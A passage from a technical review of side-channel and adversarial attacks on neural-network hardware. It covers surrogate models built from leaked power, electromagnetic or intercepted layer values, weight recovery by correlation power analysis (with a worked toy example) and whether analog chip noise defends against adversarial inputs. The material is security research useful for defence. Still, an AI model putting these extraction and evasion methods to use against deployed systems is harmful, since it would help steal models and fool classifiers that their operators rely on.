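The crossbar current is a more direct signal than this count. It is a weighted sum of quantities that belong to known inputs, so every new query narrows down the weights, whereas the number of switches does not show which units switched. In the two studies, the current helped when queries were scarce, but the switching power brought the surrogate's weights closer to the target's only with larger training sets. By then, the surrogate had already learned much of what it needed for the attack from the labels alone.

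In a one-layer linear network, the weights are the gradients of the scores with respect to the input, so a surrogate with more accurate weights also has more accurate gradients. This no longer holds once there is a hidden layer. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but may change its weight matrices a lot. A surrogate could therefore compute exactly the same function as the target and still have a large weight error.

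A surrogate can also reduce its weight error without learning anything about the target. Li and Merkel compare the training of the two networks to random walks from the same starting point. Suppose one of the target's weights has moved by 1 and the surrogate's has moved by 1, up or down at random. The squared difference is 0 or 4, with an average of 2. If the surrogate's weight had not moved, it would be 1. A term that only discouraged large changes would therefore lower the average error, and Li and Merkel think the power term probably did constrain the updates. Training another surrogate with an ordinary penalty on weight changes would show how much of the 30% came from information about the target.

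A surrogate that has learned its task better may produce weaker attacks. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) deliberately undertrained their surrogates and found that the resulting adversarial inputs transferred better, on two datasets and across five architectures. They attribute this to the undertrained surrogate's loss surface, which curves less and has fewer local maxima that hinder transfer.

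### Values intercepted from a split network

The values from even one layer carry much more information than a power reading. In some systems, a small device near the sensor runs a network's first layers and sends the resulting values to a server, which runs the rest. *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can read the transmitted values but does not have the weights of either part. If the connection is encrypted, this attacker first has to obtain the values or the key through a leak in the device. A customer of a service split this way may receive the values legitimately.

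The values arrive as one long list, so the attacker must first work out the height, width and number of channels of the original array. Neighbouring positions in an image layer tend to have similar values, so the covariance matrix of many such lists contains square blocks as wide as one row of the array. For square images, the height equals the width, and dividing the length of the list by the width squared gives the number of channels. For example, an array with 16,384 values and a width of 8 must have 256 channels. With 512 lists, Rossolini and colleagues found the correct width in every case they tested.

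The attacker then chooses some other network as the surrogate, splits it at a layer of similar depth, and inserts small adapter layers so that its first part produces an array of the same shape. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\|f_e(x) - g_e(x)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$$

where $f_e$ and $g_e$ are the first parts of the target and the surrogate, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. The output term compares the surrogate's answer with the target's class probabilities or, if these are not available, with its label. An attacker who sees no outputs uses the true label of the image.

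In the main experiments, the surrogate was a VGG16, an older type of image classifier, and learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The researchers then ran an attack called GFCS, which uses a surrogate to guide its queries to the target. The table gives the share of successful attacks on a ResNet56 within 100 queries, for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1:

| Target outputs used in training | Without intercepted values | With intercepted values | Average queries per success, without and with |
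|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | 69.6% | 96.7% | 25.2 and 10.8 |
| Labels only | 66.3% | 93.5% | 24.0 and 15.1 |
| None | 67.4% | 95.7% | 23.3 and 9.3 |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/92, so the test probably used about 92 images, but gaps of 27 points or more are much too large to be chance. The intercepted values also helped more than the outputs did. A surrogate trained with them and without any of the target's outputs reached 95.7%, compared with 69.6% for one trained on the class scores alone. Only the training avoided the target's outputs, because GFCS itself queries the target. PGD needs no queries once the surrogate exists. With a budget of 8/255, its adversarial inputs transferred 96% of the time when the surrogate was trained with the intercepted values and 61% of the time when it was trained without them.

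Rossolini and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ while setting $\beta$ to $1-\alpha$. Including the intercepted values in the loss barely improved the surrogate's accuracy on clean images but clearly improved transfer.

The attacker has to split the surrogate at a suitable depth. When the target's split was deep and the surrogate's was shallow, using the intercepted values made the attack weaker than ignoring them. The attacker can train several surrogates on the same intercepted data and choose the one with the highest clean accuracy, which tended to transfer best. A shallow split in the target may also reveal little. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, PGD at 8/255 fooled a MobileNetV2 73% of the time when both networks were split after the first block, compared with 74% without the intercepted values. Splitting after the third block raised the rate to 88%.

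Unlike probing a chip, this attack needs the values of only one layer, and the attacker receives them as exact digital numbers. The attacker needs these values only while training the surrogate, whereas a hardware-in-the-loop attack needs them at every step. After training, the attacker can attack any number of images offline. If the first layers ran on an analog chip, the intercepted values would include the chip's errors, and the surrogate might learn some of them. Rossolini and colleagues did not test this.

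### Surrogates built from the architecture alone

Some leaked signals reveal only what kind of network is running, not its weights or layer values. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor next to a graphics processor's power cable. They found that the signal depended on the type of operation and the amount of data, but not on the numbers the processor computed. An attacker can therefore use the signal to choose the surrogate's layers, but cannot add it to a training loss to correct the surrogate's weights.

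Convolutions, nonlinearities and other operations each leave a recognisable pattern in the signal, which drops sharply between operations. A neural network, trained on recordings from similar hardware, identifies the operation in each segment, and other networks estimate details such as filter sizes. An optimisation step then adjusts these estimates so that each layer's output fits the next layer's input. Maia and colleagues recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks, using a single batch of inputs for each.

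They trained surrogates with the recovered architectures on CIFAR-10 and attacked the original networks using PGD with a budget of about 8/255. For comparison, they trained surrogates with the true architecture and with each of the other architectures in the test. The table shows how often the adversarial inputs transferred. The first column of results averages over four types of graphics processor, and the last column is for an attacker who measures nothing and always guesses ResNet-18.

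| Target | Recovered architecture | True architecture | ResNet-18 as a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 92.6% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 88.3% | 93.0% | 80.3% |
| VGG-11 | 63.6% | 60.2% | 48.0% |
| VGG-16 | 69.5% | 74.3% | 86.6% |
| AlexNet | 61.1% | 62.7% | 30.6% |

Surrogates with the recovered architectures did about as well as those with the true ones, and Maia and colleagues conclude that the side channel in effect turns a black-box attack into a white-box one. But their "white-box" surrogates had the target's architecture without its weights, and attacks made with them failed against VGG-11 or AlexNet more than a third of the time.

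On average over the six targets, the recovered architectures were about 7 points better than always guessing ResNet-18, but the gain varied a lot. Knowing the architecture doubled the success rate against AlexNet and hardly mattered against the two smaller ResNets. Against VGG-16, the guess worked better than the true architecture, so similarity to the target does not guarantee a stronger attack here either. All the surrogates learned from the same dataset as the targets, which an attacker may not have.

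*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) obtained architectural details from the power and temperature readings that Nvidia's software provides to ordinary users. Seven readings per second were enough to distinguish among a set of known transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For vision transformers, it identified the model's family with an average accuracy of 84.75% and, within three families, the number of attention heads (parallel units within a layer) with 100% accuracy. Attacks using surrogates built from this information fooled two of Google's vision transformers between 83% and 99% of the time.

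They report no success rate for a surrogate built without the measurements, so it is unclear how much the leak helps. Their classifier also chooses among publicly available models. If the victim runs one of these unchanged, an attacker who identifies it can download the weights and compute exact gradients without training a surrogate. If the victim has retrained the model on private data, the public weights are still a good starting point for training a surrogate.

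Chips that compute in memory can also leak the architecture of the network they run. *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2022) recovered the type, order and size of the layers from power traces, without prior knowledge of the network. To craft adversarial inputs from the recovered architecture, an attacker would still have to train its weights on a public dataset or on the chip's outputs.

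## Recovering weights from power and electromagnetic traces

An attacker may be able to calculate the target's weights from detailed traces instead of training a surrogate. On a digital accelerator, the weights and the architecture are all the attacker needs to compute exact gradients. The usual method for recovering the weights is correlation power analysis, which cryptography researchers developed to extract secret keys from devices such as smart cards.

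### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

A digital chip typically computes a unit's weighted sum one term at a time and keeps the intermediate result in a register:

$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

The attacker knows the inputs $x_i$ and wants the weights $w_i$. The power the chip uses to store each new $z$ in a register depends slightly on the binary digits of $z$, and a leakage model expresses this dependence as a formula. The Hamming-weight model assumes the signal grows with the number of ones in the new value. The Hamming-distance model assumes it grows with the number of bits that flip when the new value replaces the old one. If the register goes from 9 (binary 1001) to 13 (binary 1101), the Hamming weight of the new value is 3 and the Hamming distance is 1.

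To find a weight, the attacker records traces of many inferences with different known inputs. For every value the weight could have, the attacker calculates what the leakage model predicts for each inference and compares these predictions with the measurements. The chosen weight is

$$\hat w_i = \arg\max_{w}\ \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{h}_w, \mathbf{t})$$

where $\mathbf{h}_w$ lists the predictions for guess $w$, and $\mathbf{t}$ lists the measured signals at the moment when the chip stores $z_{i+1}$. The correlation does not change if the signal has a constant offset or a different scale, so the attacker does not need to know how much power one bit takes.

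Suppose a unit has the secret weights 3 and 2, and the attacker knows that weights are whole numbers from 1 to 7. In four inferences the first input is 1, 3, 5 and 7. The chip stores 3, 9, 15 and 21, which have 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones in binary. If the meter shows 10 units plus 2 for every one, the attacker reads 14, 14, 18 and 16. The guesses compare as follows:

| Guess for the first weight | Predicted number of ones | Correlation with the readings |
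|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 or 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Undefined, because the prediction never changes |

The readings cannot distinguish 3 from 6, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits left without changing the number of ones.

To find the second weight, the attacker multiplies each guess by the second input and adds the product to the running sum. Suppose the second input takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 1, so that the chip stores 5, 13, 21 and 23. An attacker who chose 3 for the first weight finds a correlation of 1 for the correct second weight, 2, and at most 0.85 for any other. An attacker who chose 6 for the first weight finds a correlation of 1 for a second weight of 4. Both weights are then twice their true values, which doubles the unit's output, but smaller weights in the next layer can compensate for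 that.

An error in one recovered weight can cause errors in the weights that follow it in the sum, because the attacker uses each recovered weight in the predictions for the next. If measurement noise had led the attacker to choose 5 for the first weight, the correct second weight would have a correlation of 0, and the wrong values 3 and 4 would tie at 0.85. Errors can also spread to later layers, because the attacker has to calculate those layers' inputs from the weights recovered so far.

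### Why networks are harder than ciphers

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this method could recover a whole trained network. The researchers simulated an unrealistically strong attacker who knows the architecture and reads the exact, noise-free value of the leakage model after every addition. The first target was an image classifier with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, about 550,000 weights and 84.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It used 16-bit floating-point numbers, as networks on graphics processors often do. To simplify the problem, the researchers did not try to extract the normalisation layers' parameters.

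Under the same ideal conditions, an attack on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, recovers the full key from fewer than ten traces. The attack on the eight-layer network did not recover every weight exactly, even with 150,000 traces. The first layer's weights were easy to recover and the last layer's also converged quickly, but errors remained in several layers between them.

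Rounding is one reason an attacker may be unable to tell two close weights apart. A 16-bit floating-point number has 10 bits for its fraction, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers are wider between larger numbers. The gap is about 0.00006 near 0.1 and about 0.008 between 8 and 16. Suppose the attacker is comparing a weight of 0.1 with its nearest neighbour. If inputs are around 0.5, the two products differ by about 0.00003. When the chip adds each product to a running sum of around 10 and rounds the result, the two candidates give different sums for only about one input in 256. For the rest they collide, meaning that the chip stores the same number for both and the leakage is the same.

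Qaiss and colleagues measured how often rounding gives a weight and its most easily confused neighbour the same result. The rate averaged about 25% for the first weight in a sum, where only the multiplication rounds, and about 50% for the second. It approached 100% for weights late in a long sum, because the running sum tends to grow as the chip adds more terms. In a cipher, by contrast, the corresponding operation scrambles its input, so a small change in the key changes many bits of the result.

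The other cause is a lack of variety in the data. The attacker can distinguish two candidate values for a weight only if the weight's inputs vary. A classifier discards differences between images as they pass through its layers, so a weight in a deep layer may receive only a few distinct values, many of them zero. Qaiss and colleagues found that random noise images made this worse in nearly every layer, and that natural images worked much better. The attacker therefore needs images like those the network was trained to classify, but they need not be labelled.

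Networks with random weights were also poor test cases. When the researchers drew the weights uniformly between −5 and 5, as in some earlier work, the computed values overflowed in the fourth layer. With PyTorch's default initial weights, these values shrank towards zero. In both cases the extraction failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, whereas it got much further into the trained network.

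A third difficulty is recovering the signs of the weights. After a ReLU, all inputs to the next layer are zero or positive. Reversing the sign of every weight in a sum also reverses the sign of every non-zero result. In floating-point format this changes one bit, so the Hamming weight shifts by a nearly constant amount, which barely affects the correlation. Even with thousands of zero inputs mixed in, the predictions for the correct and reversed weights had a correlation above 0.998. The Hamming-distance model has the same problem, because the sign bit changes in both the old and the new value and the two changes cancel. The researchers corrected the signs afterwards by checking which choice made the next layer's weights easier to recover or, in the last layer, which choice classified a few labelled images correctly.

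### Approximate copies and adversarial inputs

An attacker who wants adversarial inputs does not need exact weights. Rounding mostly causes confusion between neighbouring numbers, which differ by about 0.1% or less, and such an error hardly changes the gradient. With 5,000 noise-free traces and the Hamming-distance model, the copy of the eight-layer network was about as accurate as the original. The Hamming-weight model needed 20,000. The researchers repeated the attack on two larger classifiers:

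| Network | Layers with weights | Number of weights | Accuracy of the original | Noise-free traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. For ResNet-18, the extraction failed in the second-to-last layer. The computation with 200,000 traces took about 2,400 GPU hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

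Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, roughly recovering the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had kept doubling with each layer, the eleventh would have needed about 320,000 traces, but 20,000 were enough for a working copy. Either the growth slows in later layers or those layers tolerate more errors. Three networks of different designs also provide little evidence for an exponential law.

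The copies work despite their errors because many of the errors disappear. ReLU outputs zero for both the wrong value and the right one when both are negative, and rounding removes small differences. The researchers changed one weight by the smallest possible step and found that, within a few additions, more than 80% of the running sums matched the originals. This limits the chain of errors in the integer example, where rounding cannot remove an error, although a large error can still spread.

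Adversarial inputs computed on the copies with PGD, using a budget of 5/255 and 75 steps, succeeded against the original eight-layer network about as often as inputs computed with the exact weights once the attacker had 5,000 traces for the Hamming-distance model, or 20,000 for the Hamming-weight model. A surrogate trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did worse, even though it had the same kind of labeled training data as the target. An attacker without such data would probably gain even more from the traces.

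An attacker may also benefit from an incomplete copy of the network, at least when the traces are free of noise. The attacker can tell where extraction starts to fail because the best guess for a weight no longer stands out from the others. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers before that point, reset the rest and trained them on CIFAR-10. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to come close to the target's accuracy, and the more often adversarial inputs transferred to the target. With few recovered layers, the transfer rate fell towards that of an ordinary surrogate.

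The VGG-11 extraction can miss weights that may matter more for adversarial inputs than for ordinary ones. In a fully connected layer, each weight has only one input, and if that input is zero for all recorded images, the traces contain no information about the weight. The researchers regard these weights as inactive because they don't affect how the network classifies such images. An adversarial change could in principle make one of these inputs nonzero, and the copy would then compute the wrong gradient. Convolutional layers have this problem less often because they apply the same weight at many positions in the image. The extraction of VGG-11 succeeded when the researchers chose the position with the most varied inputs, but with a fixed position it failed even with 40,000 traces.

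### What noise does to the trace count

The researchers then added random noise to the simulated signal. They measured the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ in bits, so at $\sigma = 4$ the typical noise is as large as the contribution of four ones. Recovering a working copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces at $\sigma = 4$ and about 400,000 at $\sigma = 8$. At $\sigma = 16$, 800,000 traces were not enough.

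To set a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues used BarraCUDA, a 2025 attack in which some of the same researchers recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of an Nvidia graphics processor for edge devices. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, BarraCUDA reconstructs the weights of convolutional layers with high accuracy. Qaiss and colleagues reproduced its set-up in their simulation, with random weights, random inputs and 12.24 million traces. They supplied the correct earlier weights and inputs for every guess so that errors could not spread. With $\sigma = 850$, the simulation recovered 85.76% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76.39% of the 288 in the second, in line with BarraCUDA's results. The target was a version of EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers whose smallest member has about five million weights.

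They then used trained weights and natural images, and let errors spread. With the same noise and number of traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer exactly and 1.74% of the second. It recovered 38.3% of the first layer of their own eight-layer network. So at this noise level, more than ten million traces are not enough to recover even the first layer.

These percentages count only weights that are correct to the last bit. Nearly correct weights would be almost as useful for an adversarial attack, so 33.9% may understate the quality of the first-layer copy. The copy is still probably not good enough for extracting later layers, given how poorly the second layer was recovered. The comparison also does not show which change caused most of the drop, because the weights, the images and the handling of errors all changed at once.

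By a rough calculation, a full copy is far from practical with this method. Once noise dominates the signal, the number of traces a correlation attack needs grows with the square of the noise. Going from $\sigma = 8$ to $\sigma = 850$ would therefore multiply 400,000 traces by about 11,000, to more than four billion. This estimate is for an eight-layer network and assumes that the attacker uses only one position of each filter per trace, as Qaiss and colleagues did.

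### One weight on a microcontroller

Noise is much lower on simple processors that execute one operation after another. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a 32-bit floating-point weight from a microcontroller's power draw. At the first of their five measuring points, the noise was two to three times the effect of a single bit, compared with 850 times in the estimate for the graphics processor.

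They used a profiling attack. On a board where they could set the weights, they recorded 50,000 traces with 500 random sets of weights, and calculated the average signal for each possible number of ones in the product of the first input and the first weight. Each of these averages, together with the typical spread around it, is called a template. For the attack they reprogrammed the same board with fixed weights, and computed how likely the new traces were under each guess:

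$$L(\hat w) = \sum_i \log p\big(\mathbf{t}_i \mid c_i(\hat w)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{t}_i$ contains five measurements from trace $i$, and $c_i(\hat w)$ is the number of ones that guess $\hat w$ predicts. Unlike a correlation, this score takes into account how large the signal should be, how much it fluctuates and how the five measurements vary together.

Because testing all 32-bit numbers would take too long, the search first tried 40,001 values between −2 and 2, using only the leading bits of the product. It then refined the best candidates with more bits and finally compared 22,550 exact values. The attack found the weight, 1.43, to the last bit in 99% of attempts with 171 traces, and in all attempts with 263 or more.

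Neighbouring numbers, which are hard to tell apart in 16-bit sums, were easy to exclude here. On one series of traces, the correct value scored higher than its 1,024 nearest neighbours after seven traces. This was the first product of the first sum, so there was no large running sum to round away the small differences. It took 446 traces to exclude the last of the values that differed from the correct one by a factor such as 2, 4, 16 or 256. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, which is why these candidates are as hard to exclude as the guess of 6 in the integer example.

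The experiment recovered one weight, the first of 67, in a network with four layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 units. This weight is the easiest to recover because the attacker chooses its input directly and doesn't have to recover any earlier weights. Fillo and colleagues tested a single value of the weight and used the same board for profiling and for the attack, although two boards of the same type may give slightly different signals.

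### Many multiplications at once

An accelerator performs many multiplications at the same time, and a power meter records only their combined power draw. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) tested how many units can run in parallel before this kind of attack fails. In their design, all units receive the same input in each step. Each unit multiplies it by its own 8-bit weight and adds the product to its own 32-bit running sum. The attacker guesses the weights of one unit and treats the power drawn by the others as noise.

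In a simulation without measurement noise, the attack failed once about 15 units ran in parallel. On an FPGA, with 100,000 traces, it failed at about eight. Even with a single unit, the correct guess on the FPGA had a correlation of 0.79, only slightly above the 0.77 of the best wrong guess. In the simulation, the corresponding correlations were 1 and about 0.2.

Collecting more traces would not remove the interference from other units running in parallel. Random noise averages out over many measurements, but the other units' signals depend on the same input as the target's, so they stay correlated with the attacker's guesses of the target's weight. With enough units, some wrong guess matches the combined signal better than the correct one does. The attacker could guess the weights of all units together, but with 8-bit weights, each additional unit multiplies the number of combinations by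 256. The remaining option is to measure the electromagnetic field so close to the chip that only a few units contribute. Brosch and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a highly parallel accelerator that recovered filter weights only for filters with one input and one output channel.

Brosch and colleagues also report that results barely changed when they used the weights of a trained layer. This seems to contradict Qaiss and colleagues, but the two studies tested different conditions. Brosch and colleagues supplied random inputs directly to one layer and used integers, which a 32-bit register adds without rounding. Qaiss and colleagues found that trained weights had the largest effect in deep layers, where the weights of earlier layers determine how varied the inputs are. Many accelerators for edge devices also use 8-bit integers, so rounding collisions should be less of an obstacle on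 them. Qaiss and colleagues say that integer networks may be easier to attack but did not test them.

Parallel work can also help the attacker if the units share a weight instead of an input. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked an Nvidia edge processor's Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices. A graphics processor runs its threads in groups of 32, and the threads in a group may apply the same weights to different data. The attacker can then use one guess about the weights to predict the power of the whole group. This prediction fits the measured signal better than the single-thread prediction used in BarraCUDA.

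*Kraken* also combines several moments of the same trace. A convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and a language model applies each of its weights to every word fragment in the text. Each use tests the same guess again, so the attacker needs fewer traces. A first layer that processes a 32 by 32 image uses every weight 1,024 times, and Qaiss and colleagues used only one of those uses for each guess. Combining all of them might considerably reduce the estimate of four billion traces, although neighbouring positions contain similar data and their signals may overlap in time.

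The target network in *Kraken* had two convolutional layers with 32 filters each and 8-bit weights. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the attack assumed that the attacker already knew the preceding weights, so errors in recovering them could not carry over to later ones. Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna behind glass, 100 centimetres from a large graphics processor, and found that the radiation still depended on what a language model was computing. They call this part exploratory. An attacker might not have to touch the device, but the experiment was far from copying a language model with billions of weights.

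An attacker may not need to recover all of a model's weights. Companies often adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights. An attacker who has identified the public model would then need to recover only those additional weights. This could also make a surrogate model easier to obtain, because the public part of the model already provides most of the gradient.

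Researchers disagree somewhat about what the published attacks have achieved. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has extracted the weights of every layer of a trained network of realistic depth and complexity from an edge device in this way. Mohammadi and colleagues write that an attack named NNLeak extracted full models from accelerators by correlating power traces in several stages. The two groups may differ mainly in what they count as a realistic network.

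### Finding where a unit switches on

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, recovered complete networks from a microcontroller. They used its traces only to tell whether a ReLU was on or off, which is simpler to measure than a running sum, and then calculated the weights algebraically.

The inputs at which the number entering a unit's ReLU is exactly zero, called critical points, lie on a flat surface (a hyperplane) whose direction depends only on the unit's weights. For example, if a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$, an attacker who does not know this formula can set $x_2 = 0$ and vary $x_1$. The unit is off at $x_1 = 0$ and on at $x_1 = 1$, so the attacker tries 0.5 and keeps halving the interval that contains the switching point. Twenty steps locate the critical point, here $x_1 = 0.5$, to about one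 part in a million. Repeating the search with $x_2 = 1$ gives a critical point at $x_1 = 1$.

Raising $x_2$ by 1 thus has to be offset by raising $x_1$ by 0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 times the first. The first critical point shows that the bias is also −0.5 times the first weight. The unit is on for large $x_1$, so the first weight is positive. Its size remains unknown but is not needed, because

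$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,x) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \quad \text{for } c > 0.$$

A copy with half the weights and bias gives half the output, and the attacker can double the corresponding weights in the next layer.

Earlier attacks found critical points from a network's outputs alone, but this becomes difficult in deep networks and in those that are not fully connected. Measuring a unit's state directly lets the attacker solve one layer at a time. Coqueret and colleagues sorted the electromagnetic traces into two groups without training on a copy of the device and without using class scores or the target's training data. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and can choose the inputs.

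They extracted a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters and a shortened version of MobileNetV1, a convolutional image classifier for small devices. The copy of the convolutional network gave the same answer as the original for 88.4% of inputs, and the copy of the fully connected one for 93.2%. Adversarial inputs made on the two copies fooled the originals 95.8% and 96.7% of the time. This is the strongest result so far in which an attacker used physical traces to copy a complete network and then used the copy to make working adversarial inputs. It agrees with the simulations of Qaiss and colleagues, in which approximate copies were nearly as useful as exact ones.

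The target was still a processor that computes units in sequence, using 32- or 64-bit numbers. Finding critical points requires high precision, and according to Qaiss and colleagues, the algebraic attacks that rely on outputs alone do not apply to larger convolutional networks with 16-bit numbers. On a parallel accelerator, the attacker would also have to separate one unit's state from those of many others that switch at the same time. A method that needs only one bit of information per unit may work better here than one that needs the number of 1 bits in a sum, but the experiment did not test this.

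### Chips that compute in memory

These leakage models do not apply directly to a crossbar, because it multiplies with currents and has no register that stores a running sum. In the ideal case, with the columns at zero volts, the array's total power depends on the conductances only through their sum in each row, as does the total current that Merkel used. For an array of 256 by 256 cells, the attacker can therefore determine the 256 row sums but not the 65,536 individual conductances, no matter how many inputs and traces they use.

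To recover individual weights, an attacker needs a signal to which each column contributes differently. The converters may provide one, because their power may depend on the result in each column. But if all columns convert at the same time, the meter again records a sum over units that share an input and have different weights, as in the design that Brosch and colleagues tested, except that the sum now covers 256 units instead of 15. Wire resistance could also provide such a signal, because it makes the voltage at each device depend on the device's position and on the currents around it, so the total power no longer depends on the row sums alone.

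Sapui (2026), in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argues that such errors help the attacker. It divides the conductances into an ideal and an error part, $G + \Delta G(t)$, and the power accordingly:

$$P(t) \approx v^{\top} G\,v + v^{\top} \Delta G(t)\,v$$

Sapui calls the second term the leakage. This term changes from one measurement to the next because resistive memory fluctuates, for example when a defect in a device captures and releases electrons. The formula is best treated as a rough description because it multiplies the voltages of different rows together, which does not happen in a crossbar with grounded columns. The first term also leaks information, as the row sums show.

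Sapui reports that correlation and profiling attacks recovered fixed weights in simulations of two memory technologies. The simulated circuits ranged from a single logic operation to a small network with several layers. The simulation includes the chip's supply wiring, which smooths and distorts the current before it reaches a meter, but the attacks were not run on a fabricated crossbar. The thesis supports the claim that analog errors alone do not hide the weights, but it does not show that an attacker could extract a network of useful size from a real chip.

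*Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* also used simulated power traces, and it recovered the network's architecture. These attacks usually assume that the attacker knows a lot about the hardware. *PowerGAN* (2023), another study of power leakage from in-memory chips, assumes the attacker knows the size of the memory arrays and the design of the converters around them.

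The conductances on an analog chip drift during a long series of measurements, so an attack with millions of traces would at best recover an average of the weights over that time. The attacker would then have to compute adversarial inputs for a chip that has since changed. However, the attacker has no reason to recover every weight to the last bit, because the chip does not reproduce its weights that precisely.

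## Whether hardware noise protects a model

Several groups have argued that an analog chip's errors defend its network against adversarial inputs for free. Bhattacharjee and Panda made an early version of this claim in 2020, reporting that simulated crossbars were over 10 to 20% more robust than software "without any additional optimization". Lammie and colleagues write that the robustness of the IBM chip comes at no additional hardware cost. The argument has four premises:

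- Noise makes the attacker's gradient wrong.
- The attacker cannot remove the noise.
- An adversarial input made for one chip fails on other chips.
- The chip loses little accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Attackers who compute gradients in exact arithmetic get the wrong gradients for a crossbar, so their attacks on it are weaker. But a low success rate may mean either that the noisy network has fewer adversarial inputs within the attacker's budget or that the attacker failed to find the ones that exist. Only the first gives lasting protection, because a better attack can find inputs that an earlier one missed.

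### Which noise protects most

Lammie and colleagues used their chip model to test one random error at a time. They added it to either the weights or the crossbars' outputs, and drew it either once, like a programming error, or repeatedly during operation, like read noise. To make the four cases comparable, they scaled each error until accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5 points below that of the original software network. For weight noise, this required a standard deviation of 0.123 when drawn once and 0.125 when drawn repeatedly.

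Output noise lowered PGD's success rate more than weight noise did. With mixtures of the two, again scaled to a 5-point loss, PGD's success rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of weight noise. The researchers suspect, but do not test, that this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input. Halving a layer's inputs also halves the errors from its weights, while output noise stays the same and so distorts weak signals more.

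The model's random output noise also represents small effects of wire resistance and other circuit properties. On a real chip, some of these effects repeat whenever the input repeats, so an attacker with a better model of the chip could predict them.

PGD's average success rate was the same whether the error was drawn once or repeatedly. This is surprising, because an attacker can measure a fixed error once and then account for it. A fixed weight error is part of the effective weights, which the attack on the IBM chip already estimates. A fixed output error acts like a wrong bias, and an attacker with control of the array could find it by setting all inputs to zero and averaging the outputs.

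The preprint does not specify whether the simulated attacker made the inputs for the same draw of fixed errors on which the researchers tested them, and the implications of the result depend on this. If the draws differed, the attacker made the inputs for a slightly wrong network, and estimating the errors should remove much of the protection. If the draws were the same, the attacker already had the right network, so the protection did not depend on keeping the errors secret. Testing both cases would show how much of the protection an attacker could remove by measuring the chip.

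An attacker who knows a chip's fixed errors might even do more damage than on an error-free chip. *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (2023) proposes such an attack on resistive memory. The attacker first makes an ordinary adversarial input, for example with PGD, then uses stray currents in the array to find the deviating devices and their values, and adds a second change to the input that amplifies the effect of these deviations. The method is meant to work even against networks trained on adversarial images. Like the hardware-in-the-loop attack, it requires access that an ordinary user would not have.

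### Defences that obscure the gradient

The main objection to the claim that hardware noise is a built-in defence comes from earlier software defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obscured gradients. Their adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The adversarial inputs still existed in each case, and the defence had only made them harder to find by following the gradient.

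Roy and colleagues also describe the effect of crossbar errors as gradient obfuscation. They compared their crossbars with three software defences: reducing the input to 4 bits, resizing and padding the image at random, and stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some layer values to zero. The attacker in this comparison was unaware of every defence, so the results show only how the defences perform before anyone adapts to them. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of both random defences to zero by averaging over their random choices. The crossbars similarly lost most of their apparent protection (74 to 96% in Roy and colleagues' tests) once the attacker had a matching model.

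Most of the protection in these simulations did not come from randomness. The simulated crossbars always give the same output for the same input. Tao and colleagues replaced the crossbars' errors with random noise of the same mean and standard deviation in each layer, and attacked a network that they had trained on adversarial images. The random noise added at most 4.85 points of accuracy under attack, compared with 11.59 on the crossbar. They conclude that crossbar errors have protective properties that random noise cannot reproduce. However, an attacker can learn errors that repeat exactly, and Tao and colleagues did not test an attacker that tries to.

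### Averaging over noisy runs

Random noise is harder to learn, but an attacker can average it out. The technique is called expectation over transformation. Instead of attacking one noisy run, the attacker looks for an input that raises the loss on average over the noise $n$, and estimates the gradient of this average from $K$ runs of the same input:

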